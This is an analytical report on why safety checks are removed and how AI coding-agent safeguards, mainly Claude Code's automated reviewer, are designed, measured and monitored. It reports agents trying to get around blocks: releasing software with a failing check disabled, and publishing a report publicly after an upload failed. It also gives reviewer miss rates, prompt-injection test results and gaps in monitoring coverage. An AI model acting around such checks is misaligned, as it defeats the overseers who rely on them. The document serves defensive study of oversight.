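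| Industrial machines | 27% of machines in Germany had a bypassed safeguard (10% permanently, 17% temporarily) | DGUV, by averaging 839 people's estimates | Moderate: 43% of the reasons in an earlier study concerned speed or output, but mostly experts gave them |
| Software testing | Under 1% of commits in 15 Java systems disabled a test | Kim and colleagues, by counting | Weak: developers recorded slowness or expense for 5% of sampled tests |
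| Software updates | None | Companies describe single cases after outages | Strong for Cloudflare's fast route, mixed or absent elsewhere |
| AI coding agents | 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed | Anthropic, from its own data | Moderate: vendors and customers complain of waiting, but these users' reasons are unknown |

Even the strong entries may involve other motives. Lee named lower latency as a main reason for using sponsored access, but also listed volume discounts and extra revenue. For AI agents, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the default settings prevent a developer from starting a large task and walking away. Vorwerck adds that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. These are plausible reasons for bypassing the prompts, but they come from the vendor.

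### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The four percentages can't usefully be averaged, because they are shares of trading volume, machines, commits and sessions. Even within one company, the rate can differ several-fold depending on the unit. Suppose a firm has 200 checks, of which ten are off all year and another 40 are off for one month each. The firm could truthfully report that 25% of its checks were off at some point in the year, or that its average check was off 6.7% of the time. The figure for Java tests counts only the act of disabling them, not how long they stayed off, which for many was more than two years.

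The methods also differ. Kim and colleagues counted changes in stored code, while DGUV averaged opinions. An average would give both the same weight.

It is unknown how often companies skip staged release of software updates, because the recorded cases come from outage reports, and a company that skips it without an outage has nothing to report. Ten accidents in a year could mean that 100 companies lack a check and one in ten has an accident, or that 10,000 lack it and one in a thousand does. The enforcement cases against trading firms after 2011 have the same limitation.

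To measure properly how often checks are removed, researchers would start with a random sample of teams and a list of the checks each team is supposed to have. They would log each change that disabled a check, created an exemption or moved a threshold, along with the date, the person responsible and the reason given at the time. They would also need to send each check a harmless test action that it should block, because a log of deliberate changes would miss a check that engineers had broken by accident, such as Knight Capital's order counter.

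A study of whether pressure causes removals would have to compare teams whose output targets had risen with similar teams whose targets had not. He and colleagues came fairly close by following one company before and after it set out to double its output, but they had no comparison company.

### Who gained, and who carried the risk

| Case | Form | Who gained | Who bore the risk | Record of the change |
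|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naked access | Exemption | Clients gained speed and brokers gained business | The broker, and other firms if it failed | Brokers knew, but no public record marked the orders |
| MF Global's failed limit | Disabled or misconfigured (disputed) | The firm, if the aim was speed | The firm | No published record shows who set it |
| Citigroup's price threshold | Loosened limit | Presumably traders, through fewer interruptions | The firm and other investors | Staff raised it on purpose, then nobody reviewed it for two years |
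| Machine guards | Disabled | Operators and often their employers | Mainly operators | German accident reports left it out |
| Java tests | Disabled | Developers with work to merge | Users and later developers | Version control stored every change |
| Cloudflare's firewall rules, 2019 | Exemption | Customers who needed quick protection | Customers and their visitors | A written procedure allowed it |
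| Claude Code's bypass mode | Disabled | The user | The user and anyone relying on systems the agent could change | Anthropic's data show it |

In nearly all of these cases, the benefit of removing a check was immediate and almost certain, while the harm was unlikely and might be years away. The fact that somebody else would bear the loss explains naked access fairly well, but it doesn't explain why machine operators bypass guards that protect their own hands.

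Keeping a record was also not enough to get a check restored. Anyone could look up the disabled Java tests, yet many stayed off after developers had fixed the related issue. A removal can therefore go unnoticed because people don't know the check is gone, or because they know but may no longer see its absence as a danger.

### Pressure to save money and effort

The best-known general explanation comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. The paper describes work as a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first means the company fails financially, crossing the second means the workload becomes unacceptable, and crossing the third, the limit of acceptable performance, may cause an accident.

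Inside this space, people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers press for lower costs and workers discover easier methods, so work drifts away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. Rasmussen thought that major accidents such as those at Bhopal and Chernobyl came from this kind of drift rather than from a coincidence of independent errors.

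He also explained that nobody notices because hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so breaching one has no immediate, visible effect. Suppose three independent checks each miss one dangerous action in 100. Together they miss one in a million, and without one of them they miss one in 10,000. For a team that handles 100 dangerous actions a year, removing a check makes accidents a hundred times more frequent, from one every 10,000 years on average to one every 100 years. The team will probably see no accidents either way.

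How far one person can safely go also depends on what others have already done. In Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, people responsible for ship design, cargo, passengers and schedules had each tried to save money in their own area. None of them could easily see how their decisions combined.

The German machine guards fit this account best, because workers bypassed them both to raise output and to make the job easier. Naked access also fits, since competition rewarded the brokers that offered it, and so does the spread of broad permission rules among Claude Code's users. Knight Capital fits only the part about layers. Its engineers broke the counter by mistake, and nobody noticed for seven years because the function it protected was not in use.

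*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that was built on Rasmussen's ideas and reproduced the drift. The result supports the claim that such pressures could produce drift, but a simulation cannot show that they did so in a real company.

Erik Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* (2013) describes a broader idea, the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. By his definition, which the blogger mamund (2014) quotes, people and organisations "frequently – or always" have to divide time and effort between preparing an activity and doing it. When output matters most, they favour efficiency. A pre-execution check is a form of preparation, so the principle covers almost any deliberate decision to skip one, including the skipped gas washes at Sterigenics.

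In another passage that mamund (2014) quotes, Hollnagel warned that requiring thoroughness everywhere would devastate productivity without necessarily making anyone safer, as happens when employees protest by following every rule. He suggested insisting on thoroughness at critical handoffs between subsystems. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage happened at such a handoff, between a database and the system that distributed its output.

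According to mamund (2014), Hollnagel also argued that a machine makes this trade-off only if its designers build it in, and that it then follows a fixed procedure instead of a rule of thumb. Engineers at Facebook, for example, can measure how many failures their test-selection system misses and adjust it, whereas no such measurement exists when a worker defeats a safety guard.

### How a warning comes to look normal

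People may also see signs of danger and gradually stop treating them as warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this the normalisation of deviance. She compared the losses of NASA's space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Hot gas had eroded Challenger's rubber seals on earlier flights, and foam debris had struck shuttles long before it destroyed Columbia. Engineers had repeatedly judged both problems acceptable.

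Each decision made sense to the people involved. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, which suggested that they had solved the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely, and others were so common that they seemed normal. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the flaws did not threaten the shuttle.

Despite pressure to meet the launch schedule, NASA always stopped flights to repair clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. But according to Vaughan, the schedule left no time to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

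Senior officials depended on the project teams for information, so they did not correct these judgements. NASA had a four-level review before each launch, but each level built on the analysis from the level below. The agency's internal safety staff relied on NASA for funding and could not run independent tests. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", although nobody was hiding anything and everyone at the agency knew about both problems.

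Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that apparent rule violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules", which included a formal process for waiving requirements. The people responsible for the risk had therefore put their decisions on record, and following the procedure helped convince them that they had done everything necessary.

Vaughan's explanation closely fits the warning at MF Global a month before its loss, because the suspicious trades had made money. CrowdStrike was similarly reassured by earlier updates that had worked. The explanation fits less well where nobody examined the warning. Knight's staff generally did not read the emails about its router, so they could not have decided that the messages were normal.

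### Why prevention earns no credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman conducted more than a dozen detailed case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. They found that the companies tended to reward people who rescued a late project and to overlook people whose maintenance or training had prevented a crisis.

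In their model, a company's ability to do good work is a stock that people build up through maintenance and improvement and that declines when they neglect it. If managers demand more output, workers can save time by cutting maintenance. Output rises immediately, but the stock falls slowly, so the company has a "grace period". When performance drops, managers often respond with more pressure, which leads to more shortcuts.

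Managers may also draw the wrong lesson from the early gain. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each worker. Workers find two by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting training and improvement. The manager attributes all six to harder work, three times the true figure, and concludes that the workers had been slacking. This mistake is more likely when workers hide their shortcuts to avoid blame.

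The software company that He and colleagues studied might be in such a grace period, since human review declined without a visible fall in quality. But the same pattern would appear if the lost reviews had not been preventing much harm.

Removing a pre-execution check can give managers even less warning than neglecting maintenance. A neglected machine usually produces more defects as it wears out, whereas a missing order limit may have no effect for years and then allow one enormous loss.

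Managers have more reason to keep a check if it records what it blocks. Anthropic reported that its automated reviewer had denied something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May. It also described an internal case in which the reviewer stopped commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Such records can also mislead, because false positives inflate the number of blocks. A check that guards against a very rare disaster may seem useless because it seldom blocks anything.

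### Explanations that fit every accident

One objection to all four accounts is that they can explain any accident in hindsight. Every company has budgets and deadlines, so an investigator who looks for pressure will find some. Rasmussen noted a similar problem with blaming human error. People practically never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident an investigator can easily find someone who broke one. Hollnagel's "or always" makes his principle especially hard to test, because a trade-off that is always present cannot explain why one firm had an accident and another did not.

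A fair test of Rasmussen's account must include firms that kept their checks under the same pressure. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs offered only filtered access while their rivals sold faster, unfiltered access. Rasmussen wrote only that drift was "very likely", so these exceptions do not refute him, but his account gives no way to predict which firms will resist.

The study of continuous integration is another test. Most of the projects had left a build broken for days, but very few had slow builds, so delay cannot explain most of these cases. A supporter of Rasmussen could argue that builds stayed broken because repairing them takes effort, and workers drift towards less effort. This may be right, but it also shows how easily the theory can be made to fit an unfavourable result.

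The accounts explain why a removal goes unnoticed more convincingly than why it happens. Most actions are harmless, so work usually goes on as before when a check disappears, whether someone removed it for speed or broke it by mistake. The danger is that people then take the lack of problems as proof that the check was unnecessary.

### What a clean record proves

Statisticians have a simple way to judge how much a clean record proves. Suppose each run of a system has the same unknown probability *p* of causing harm. The chance of *n* harmless runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

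This is the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths. They state the rule for series of more than 30 cases.

A team might consider removing a check that costs ten cents a run. After 10,000 clean runs, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about one run in 3,300. If one failure costs $10 million, the expected loss could be as high as $3,000 a run. The team would need about 300 million clean runs to show from the clean record alone that the check costs more than the harm it could prevent. If a failure cost only $100, 3,000 clean runs would be enough.

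O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule requires independent runs with a constant probability of harm. Real systems often don't meet these conditions. Neither CrowdStrike's earlier updates nor the regional release of Google's quota check had triggered the faulty code, so the number of clean runs relevant to these faults was zero.

The runs must also have taken place without the check. If a check has been blocking dangerous actions all year, a year without accidents is no argument for removing it. The team would have to work out how much harm the blocked actions would have done.

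The $3,000 is a pessimistic limit rather than a best estimate, and there is a good objection to using an upper bound like this in a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that such cautious figures can backfire in later calculations, and that it is better "to be candid than conservative". The paper recommends starting from what people already know about the risk, then using the whole range of plausible rates.

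The estimated chance of harm depends heavily on what the team assumes before counting its clean runs. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible rate as equally likely at first. Under this rule, the chance of harm on the next run after *n* clean runs is 1/(*n* + 2). After 10,000 clean runs, that is about 0.01%, or an expected loss of $1,000 a run if an accident costs $10 million. If the team also has evidence from similar systems that it considers equivalent to one accident in a million runs, the expected loss falls to about $10 a run.

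Using prior knowledge is reasonable, but a team that wants to drop a check has a motive to choose an optimistic comparison. The team should be able to explain why the systems it chose are similar to its own, especially when that choice changes the answer a hundredfold.

### What sampling can catch

Sampling is more likely to catch a fault that repeats than a single mistake. Suppose a team checks a random share *s* of actions, and each check catches a dangerous action with probability *d*. Sampling then prevents a one-off harm with probability *sd*. If the same fault occurs *k* times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − *sd*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

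With 1% of actions checked and a 90% detection rate, the team would stop a one-off harm only 0.9% of the time. It would have about a 99% chance of catching a fault that repeated 500 times, but an average of about 110 harmful actions would go through before the first catch, so sampling repeated faults is mostly a form of monitoring.

In December 2005, the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities made a one-off mistake that checking 1% of orders would almost certainly have missed. According to the SEC, a trader meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares at one yen, and the exchange's rules did not allow anyone to cancel the resulting trade. Knight's faulty router produced about 1,500 trades a second, so testing 1% of its outgoing orders against the original customer orders would very probably have exposed the fault within a second, though someone would still have needed to connect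 that test to an automatic stop.

The formula also assumes that detection attempts are independent. But a check that cannot detect a particular kind of fault will miss it every time. If 90% means that the check can detect nine kinds of fault out of ten, the chance of catching a fault that repeats 500 times is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>), or about 89%, and no number of repetitions can raise it above 90%.

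### When it is sound to drop or sample a check

Dropping a check is sound when its average cost per action, *c*, including delays and false positives, is greater than the average loss it prevents. That loss is *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *d* is the share of those that the check catches, and *L* is the loss each one would cause if it weren't caught.

The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming applied a version of this comparison to factory parts, assuming that inspection catches every defect. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of his examples. A television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and a bad one cost $30 to repair later. Testing would have saved money if more than 1% of circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In a department store, checking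 a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Mistakes affected 0.1% of transactions, twice the break-even rate of 0.05%, so the store should have checked them all.

Under Deming's assumptions, checking only a fraction of actions is never cheaper than both checking all of them and checking none. If the team checks a share *s* of actions, its average cost is *pL* + *s*(*c* − *pdL*). The team should therefore check everything if *c* is less than *pdL*, because each extra check saves money, and nothing if *c* is greater, because each check loses money.

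Sampling can still be worthwhile as a way to monitor the defect rate. Deming's rule works only while that rate is stable, and a company that stops sampling will not know if it has changed. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is under control.

Inspecting a sample can give very little direct protection. Baudin considers a supplier that delivers 1,000 parts a day and had three defective parts in its last million. An uninspected delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects, and inspecting 260 parts raises that chance only to 99.7%. Baudin recommends treating even one defective part as a sign that something has changed, then inspecting every part until the supplier fixes the problem. Facebook's test selection is similarly sound because regular full runs back up the sample.

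In his examples, Deming also assumes that a later test will find the fault and that someone can repair it at a known cost. A later test can't restore a deleted database or a worker's lost hand. Baudin adds that even for ordinary parts, much of the cost of a missed defect is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. If nobody can estimate the loss, a company can't use the formula to justify removing the check.

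The same arithmetic can support dropping some approval prompts. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and does $10,000 of damage, for an average expected loss of $1 per command. If a person paid $60 an hour spends ten seconds on each prompt, each review costs about 17 cents. At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, a prompt prevents about 14 cents of damage on average, slightly less than it costs. If the dangerous command did $1 million of damage instead, the prompt would prevent nearly $14 on average, far more than it costs. This is a reason to keep human approval for the most damaging commands even if a team drops it for the rest.

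Such a calculation can go wrong when two teams each rely on the other's check. Suppose each check catches 90% of dangerous commands independently, costs 20 cents, and faces the same average risk of $1 per command:

| Checks in use | Cost of checking | Remaining expected harm | Total per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $0.40 | $0.01 | $0.41 |
| One | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Neither | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

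Each team can correctly calculate that its own check adds only nine cents of protection while the other team's check is running. Either team could save money by dropping its check, but if both drop theirs without telling each other, the cost more than doubles. Chicago Fed researchers found that trading firms, brokers and exchanges could make the same mistake, because each could assume that another was doing the checking.

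## What keeps an agent's safeguards in place

Dropping a safety check saves time immediately, while the harm may come years later and fall on someone else. Designers of AI agents can weaken this incentive by making a check so quick and easy that removing it gains little, and by taking the decision away from the person who is waiting. The best-documented attempt is the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, though most of the figures about it come from its developer, Anthropic.

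### Making the check cheap

An agent usually waits for the result of one action before choosing the next, so delays add up. An automated check that takes half a second on each of 200 tool calls adds 100 seconds. That is less than 3% of an hour-long task, and few people would bother to turn the check off. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each call would add more than half an hour.

Anthropic reduces the delay partly by leaving many actions unreviewed. In its post on how it built auto mode, Anthropic divides actions into three tiers:

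- Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written.
- Edits to files inside the project also run at once.
- Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only "block" or "allow", with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action runs. If it answers "block", the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse nearly all the text processing from the first.

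If the first stage takes *c*<sub>1</sub> seconds, the second takes *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the first flags a share *f* of actions, the average delay is *c*<sub>1</sub> + *f* × *c*<sub>2</sub>. Suppose the stages take 0.2 and 5 seconds. Anthropic's first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, so the average delay would be 0.2 + 0.085 × 5, or about 0.6 seconds. Reviewing 200 calls would take about two minutes, compared with nearly 17 if every call went straight to the second stage. Most actions would be delayed by 0.2 seconds, and about one in twelve by 5.2. The second stage accounts for about two-thirds of the average delay, so halving the number of flags would save more time than halving the first stage.

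Anthropic measured both kinds of error at each stage. An action is "overeager" if the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

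The second stage can only cancel blocks, because it never sees an action that the first stage allowed. Adding it therefore could not reduce the number of dangerous actions missed, and the only uncertainty is how many more it would miss. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, and a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs, though Anthropic does not explain it. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these 52 actions, so it might do worse on new ones. The invented attempts are less realistic, but there are far more of them, and misses roughly tripled there too.

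Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed dangerous action would do. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage avoids about 810 false blocks and lets through about 0.1 more dangerous actions, or one extra miss for every 7,800 false blocks avoided. If each false block delays the agent by 30 seconds, avoiding 7,800 of them saves 65 hours. That saving is worth the loss of a scratch file but not of a company's main database. A designer could reasonably make the first stage's block final for the most destructive commands and let the second stage review the other blocks. Using the first stage alone for everything would probably backfire, because users who met 17 false blocks in every 200 calls might well turn the reviewer off.

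A reviewer that reasons more does not necessarily catch more dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

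A check also uses computing power, which someone has to pay for. Anthropic says only that the agent reviewer needs a small number of extra tokens, the units of text that a model processes, for each call. It has given firmer numbers for its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons. In early 2025 these added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In January 2026 Anthropic described a redesign in which a first stage that uses little computing passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. The redesign needed a fortieth of the computing of a version that ran a full classifier on every exchange. Screening conversations is a different job from judging commands, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much computing an agent's reviewer needs, but they suggest that expense is becoming a weaker reason to leave a check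 out.

### Blocking what cannot be undone

Most actions do not need a slow check, because someone can reverse them if monitoring finds a problem. Anthropic roughly estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, which would mean fewer than two in a session of 200. Reviewing each of those for a minute would delay the work by less than two minutes. The trading cases support focusing slow checks on irreversible actions, since MF Global's staff found the wheat position only after most of the damage was done.

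According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code by default asks for approval before making a deletion that it recognises as threatening critical folders, even when the user has chosen to bypass permission checks. In auto mode, the reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, whatever the user has asked for.

Irreversible actions can be hard to identify in advance because the same command may be harmless in one place and ruinous in another. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have been a colleague's. Sending code to a private team repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may expose it permanently.

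The remedy is to give the reviewer more facts about the few commands where they matter. Anthropic now supplies the state of the project before any command that could discard unsaved work, and checks whether code is being sent to a public or private destination. These lookups presumably take extra time, but few actions need them. When the facts are unavailable, the safe assumption is that the action cannot be undone. The reviewer has a similar instruction to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

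Reading a file or web page is also risky because the text can contain instructions meant to take over the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Claude Code lets the agent read without a review, but a separate filter scans the content and adds a warning if it looks hostile. The warning does not stop the agent, so protection still depends on the reviewer blocking any harmful action the agent tries next.

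### Control outside the team that waits

The person who waits for a check should not be the only one who decides whether it runs. The SEC followed this principle when it put brokers, rather than their fast-trading clients, in charge of pre-trade limits. In Claude Code, administrators can choose the starting mode for a whole organisation, and Garner Health used this to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Rules that forbid an action hold in every mode, including bypass mode. The agent must also have no part in deciding whether a check runs, so one of the reviewer's default rules blocks the agent from editing its own permission settings.

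AI companies also need to protect safeguards from their own employees' mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intends.

OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a company write its policy as a software package, separate from any one application, that automatically checks every call to a model. OpenAI argues that this speeds up delivery because teams no longer wait for a security review of each project. The guide is partly an advertisement for OpenAI's tools, and it offers no measurements to support the claim. The package also has a practical limit, since each team has to install it. A company could go further and run the checks on a shared gateway that carries all its agents' requests. The checks would then delay every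 team equally, much as they delayed traders equally when an exchange ran them.

When a platform's owner controls the safeguards, it may also be tempted to weaken them, because it wants speed too. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a release on 1 July that let the agent carry on if its request for direction went unanswered for 60 seconds. Alders calls this an "efficiency bypass" and complains that the documentation was updated only afterwards. This is one developer's account, and Alders found evidence about the motive but no confirmation. If the account is right, a single vendor decision weakened a human check for many users at once. Companies can limit this risk by having an administrator approve any update that changes how the agent asks for permission, though this would also delay security fixes.

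Compulsory checks can also become a formality. Merrill Lynch had the order limits that US rules required, but set some of them too high to be useful. A team that has to run a reviewer could add exceptions until it blocks almost nothing, and an administrator who only asks whether the reviewer is on would not notice. Requiring a result, such as blocking a particular set of test commands, is better because a check that never blocks anything would fail.

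### Exemptions that end

Claude Code's auto mode ignores the very broad allow-rules that many users have written, because those rules would let the commands that could do the most damage run without the reviewer ever seeing them. Narrow rules, such as one that permits a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules will never be complete.

This only suspends the exemptions. The user's settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A better exemption would name the permitted action, who approved it, why, and when it ends. For example, a developer might let an agent change the structure of a test database until the current session ends. Tying the end to the task, as a special operating mode on a factory machine can, works better than relying on someone to remember, which failed with Citigroup's pandemic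 threshold.

Expiry dates create frequent renewal requests, which people could end up approving as carelessly as they approve commands. A team with 40 exemptions that each last a month would face about two requests every working day. But if somebody ignores a request, the check comes back, whereas a forgotten permanent exemption leaves it off. A log of use would reduce the number of requests, because exemptions that nobody had used in the past month could lapse without one. If 30 of the 40 were unused, the team would have only ten to consider.

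### Proving that the check still runs

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping someone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested those models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew these figures from the company's August 2026 risk report. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so routine monitoring could not reveal the gap.

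Anthropic then used a model to search the contractors' side of the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but said it made other similar problems more likely. There is no sign that speed was the reason or that anyone decided to leave the contractors' platforms unprotected, so this looks like a quiet removal.

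A daily test could have exposed the gap much sooner. A program would send every route a harmless request that a working filter always blocks, and raise an alarm if one got through. But the test can cover only the routes the company knows about, and Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not included the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. A company should therefore build its list of routes from records of where its models are in use, since engineers may forget some.

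The same method works for an agent's reviewer. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used dangerous commands that could never run, and a company could plant similar ones in ordinary sessions. At its measured catch rate of 89%, the reviewer would miss about one command in nine, so a single miss would not prove that it had stopped working. If the misses were independent, it would miss three different commands in a row only about once in 750 attempts, so three misses in a row would be a good reason to investigate.

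Planted commands show that a check is running but reveal little about how it handles unfamiliar dangers, and engineers may tune a reviewer to pass the tests it regularly faces. New attacks from outsiders are more informative. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode over two weeks. After engineers had strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the old and new attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. OpenAI's guide recommends sending test attacks along the same path as users' requests, so that the test covers the system as people use it.

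A check's detection rate also means little without knowing what share of actions it covers. If a reviewer catches 89% of the dangerous actions it examines but examines only half of them, it stops less than 45% of the total. According to Anthropic's August risk report, one internal monitor covered roughly half of the tokens the company's agent software handled. The company has separately reported extending its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents, but it gave no new percentage. Token coverage also doesn't show how many dangerous actions are covered, because half the tokens could include nearly all of those actions or very few.

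A company could publish the overall percentage of routes it monitors and show the list of unmonitored routes to an outside evaluator in confidence. Companies may object that publishing coverage would help attackers, but attackers would need the list to know where to look.

### A safer route after a block

False positives are much less of a problem if the agent can recover from them. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue without working around the block. After repeated blocks, the program asks the user what to do, or stops if the agent is running unattended.

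Whether a block ends the session or only leads to a retry makes a big difference in long sessions. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 reviewed actions would contain 0.8 false blocks on average. If every block ended the session, as it does with the guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, about 55% of harmless sessions would fail (1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup>). If each block instead led to a 30-second retry, the average delay would be 24 seconds per session. Users have little reason to turn off a check that delays them by 24 seconds, but a strong reason to turn off one that ends more than half of their harmless sessions.

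When an action is blocked, the agent may find a good alternative or stop and ask the user. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do next. OpenAI reports similar results for Codex, which continued safely after four of seven blocks.

But retries also give a dangerous agent more chances. If the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each overeager action, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time. Agents do sometimes respond to a block by trying to get around it. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's software release failed an advance check, and the agent then tried to release the software with the check turned off. This behaviour is much like a machine operator's,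 and auto mode is meant to block it.

The 43% is probably too pessimistic when the agent obeys the instruction, because its next attempt should be safer. It may be about right for an agent that keeps pursuing the same forbidden result. The limits on repeated blocks restrict that agent, but they count all blocks alike. It would be safer to call a person after a single blocked attempt at something irreversible, and to allow retries only for actions where mistakes are easy to repair.

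### One reviewer for everyone

An automated reviewer has the same blind spots in every session, whereas thousands of people approving commands by hand make different mistakes. An outage can also affect all the reviewer's users at once, as happened when Google's quota check failed. If the system fails closed, an outage is easy to notice, but a blind spot may stay hidden until an attacker finds it or a user runs into it.

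Separate layers of protection help if they fail in different ways. Claude Code has a filter that checks what the agent reads and a reviewer that checks what the agent is about to do. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions, so neither the agent's arguments nor text from a hostile web page can reach it directly. This also means the reviewer sometimes lacks useful facts. If an agent proposes to delete a numbered job that the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot check whether the number came from a search or was made up.

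These layers are not fully independent, because Anthropic trains both the agents and the models that review them, and related models may share weaknesses. Fixed rules that forbid particular commands avoid this problem because they do not rely on a model's judgement, but they cover only the dangers somebody thought to list.

A commissioned test gives some idea of how much a reviewer adds. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the reviewer, which is less than one success in 720. The result therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is almost no evidence of the reviewer's effect. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and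 5.8% of the time with Codex's automated reviewer, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so a newer test might produce different results.

### What outsiders can see

Customers and regulators must take most of these figures on trust. They can read how a reviewer should work, but they cannot see how many actions bypass it or how often staff turn it off. METR, an independent evaluator, has examined Anthropic's safeguards more closely than the public can. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims.

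Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This supports the objection, since a careful outsider who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

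Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not check the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but an arrangement that lets a company suppress an unfavourable review gives little assurance about future reviews.

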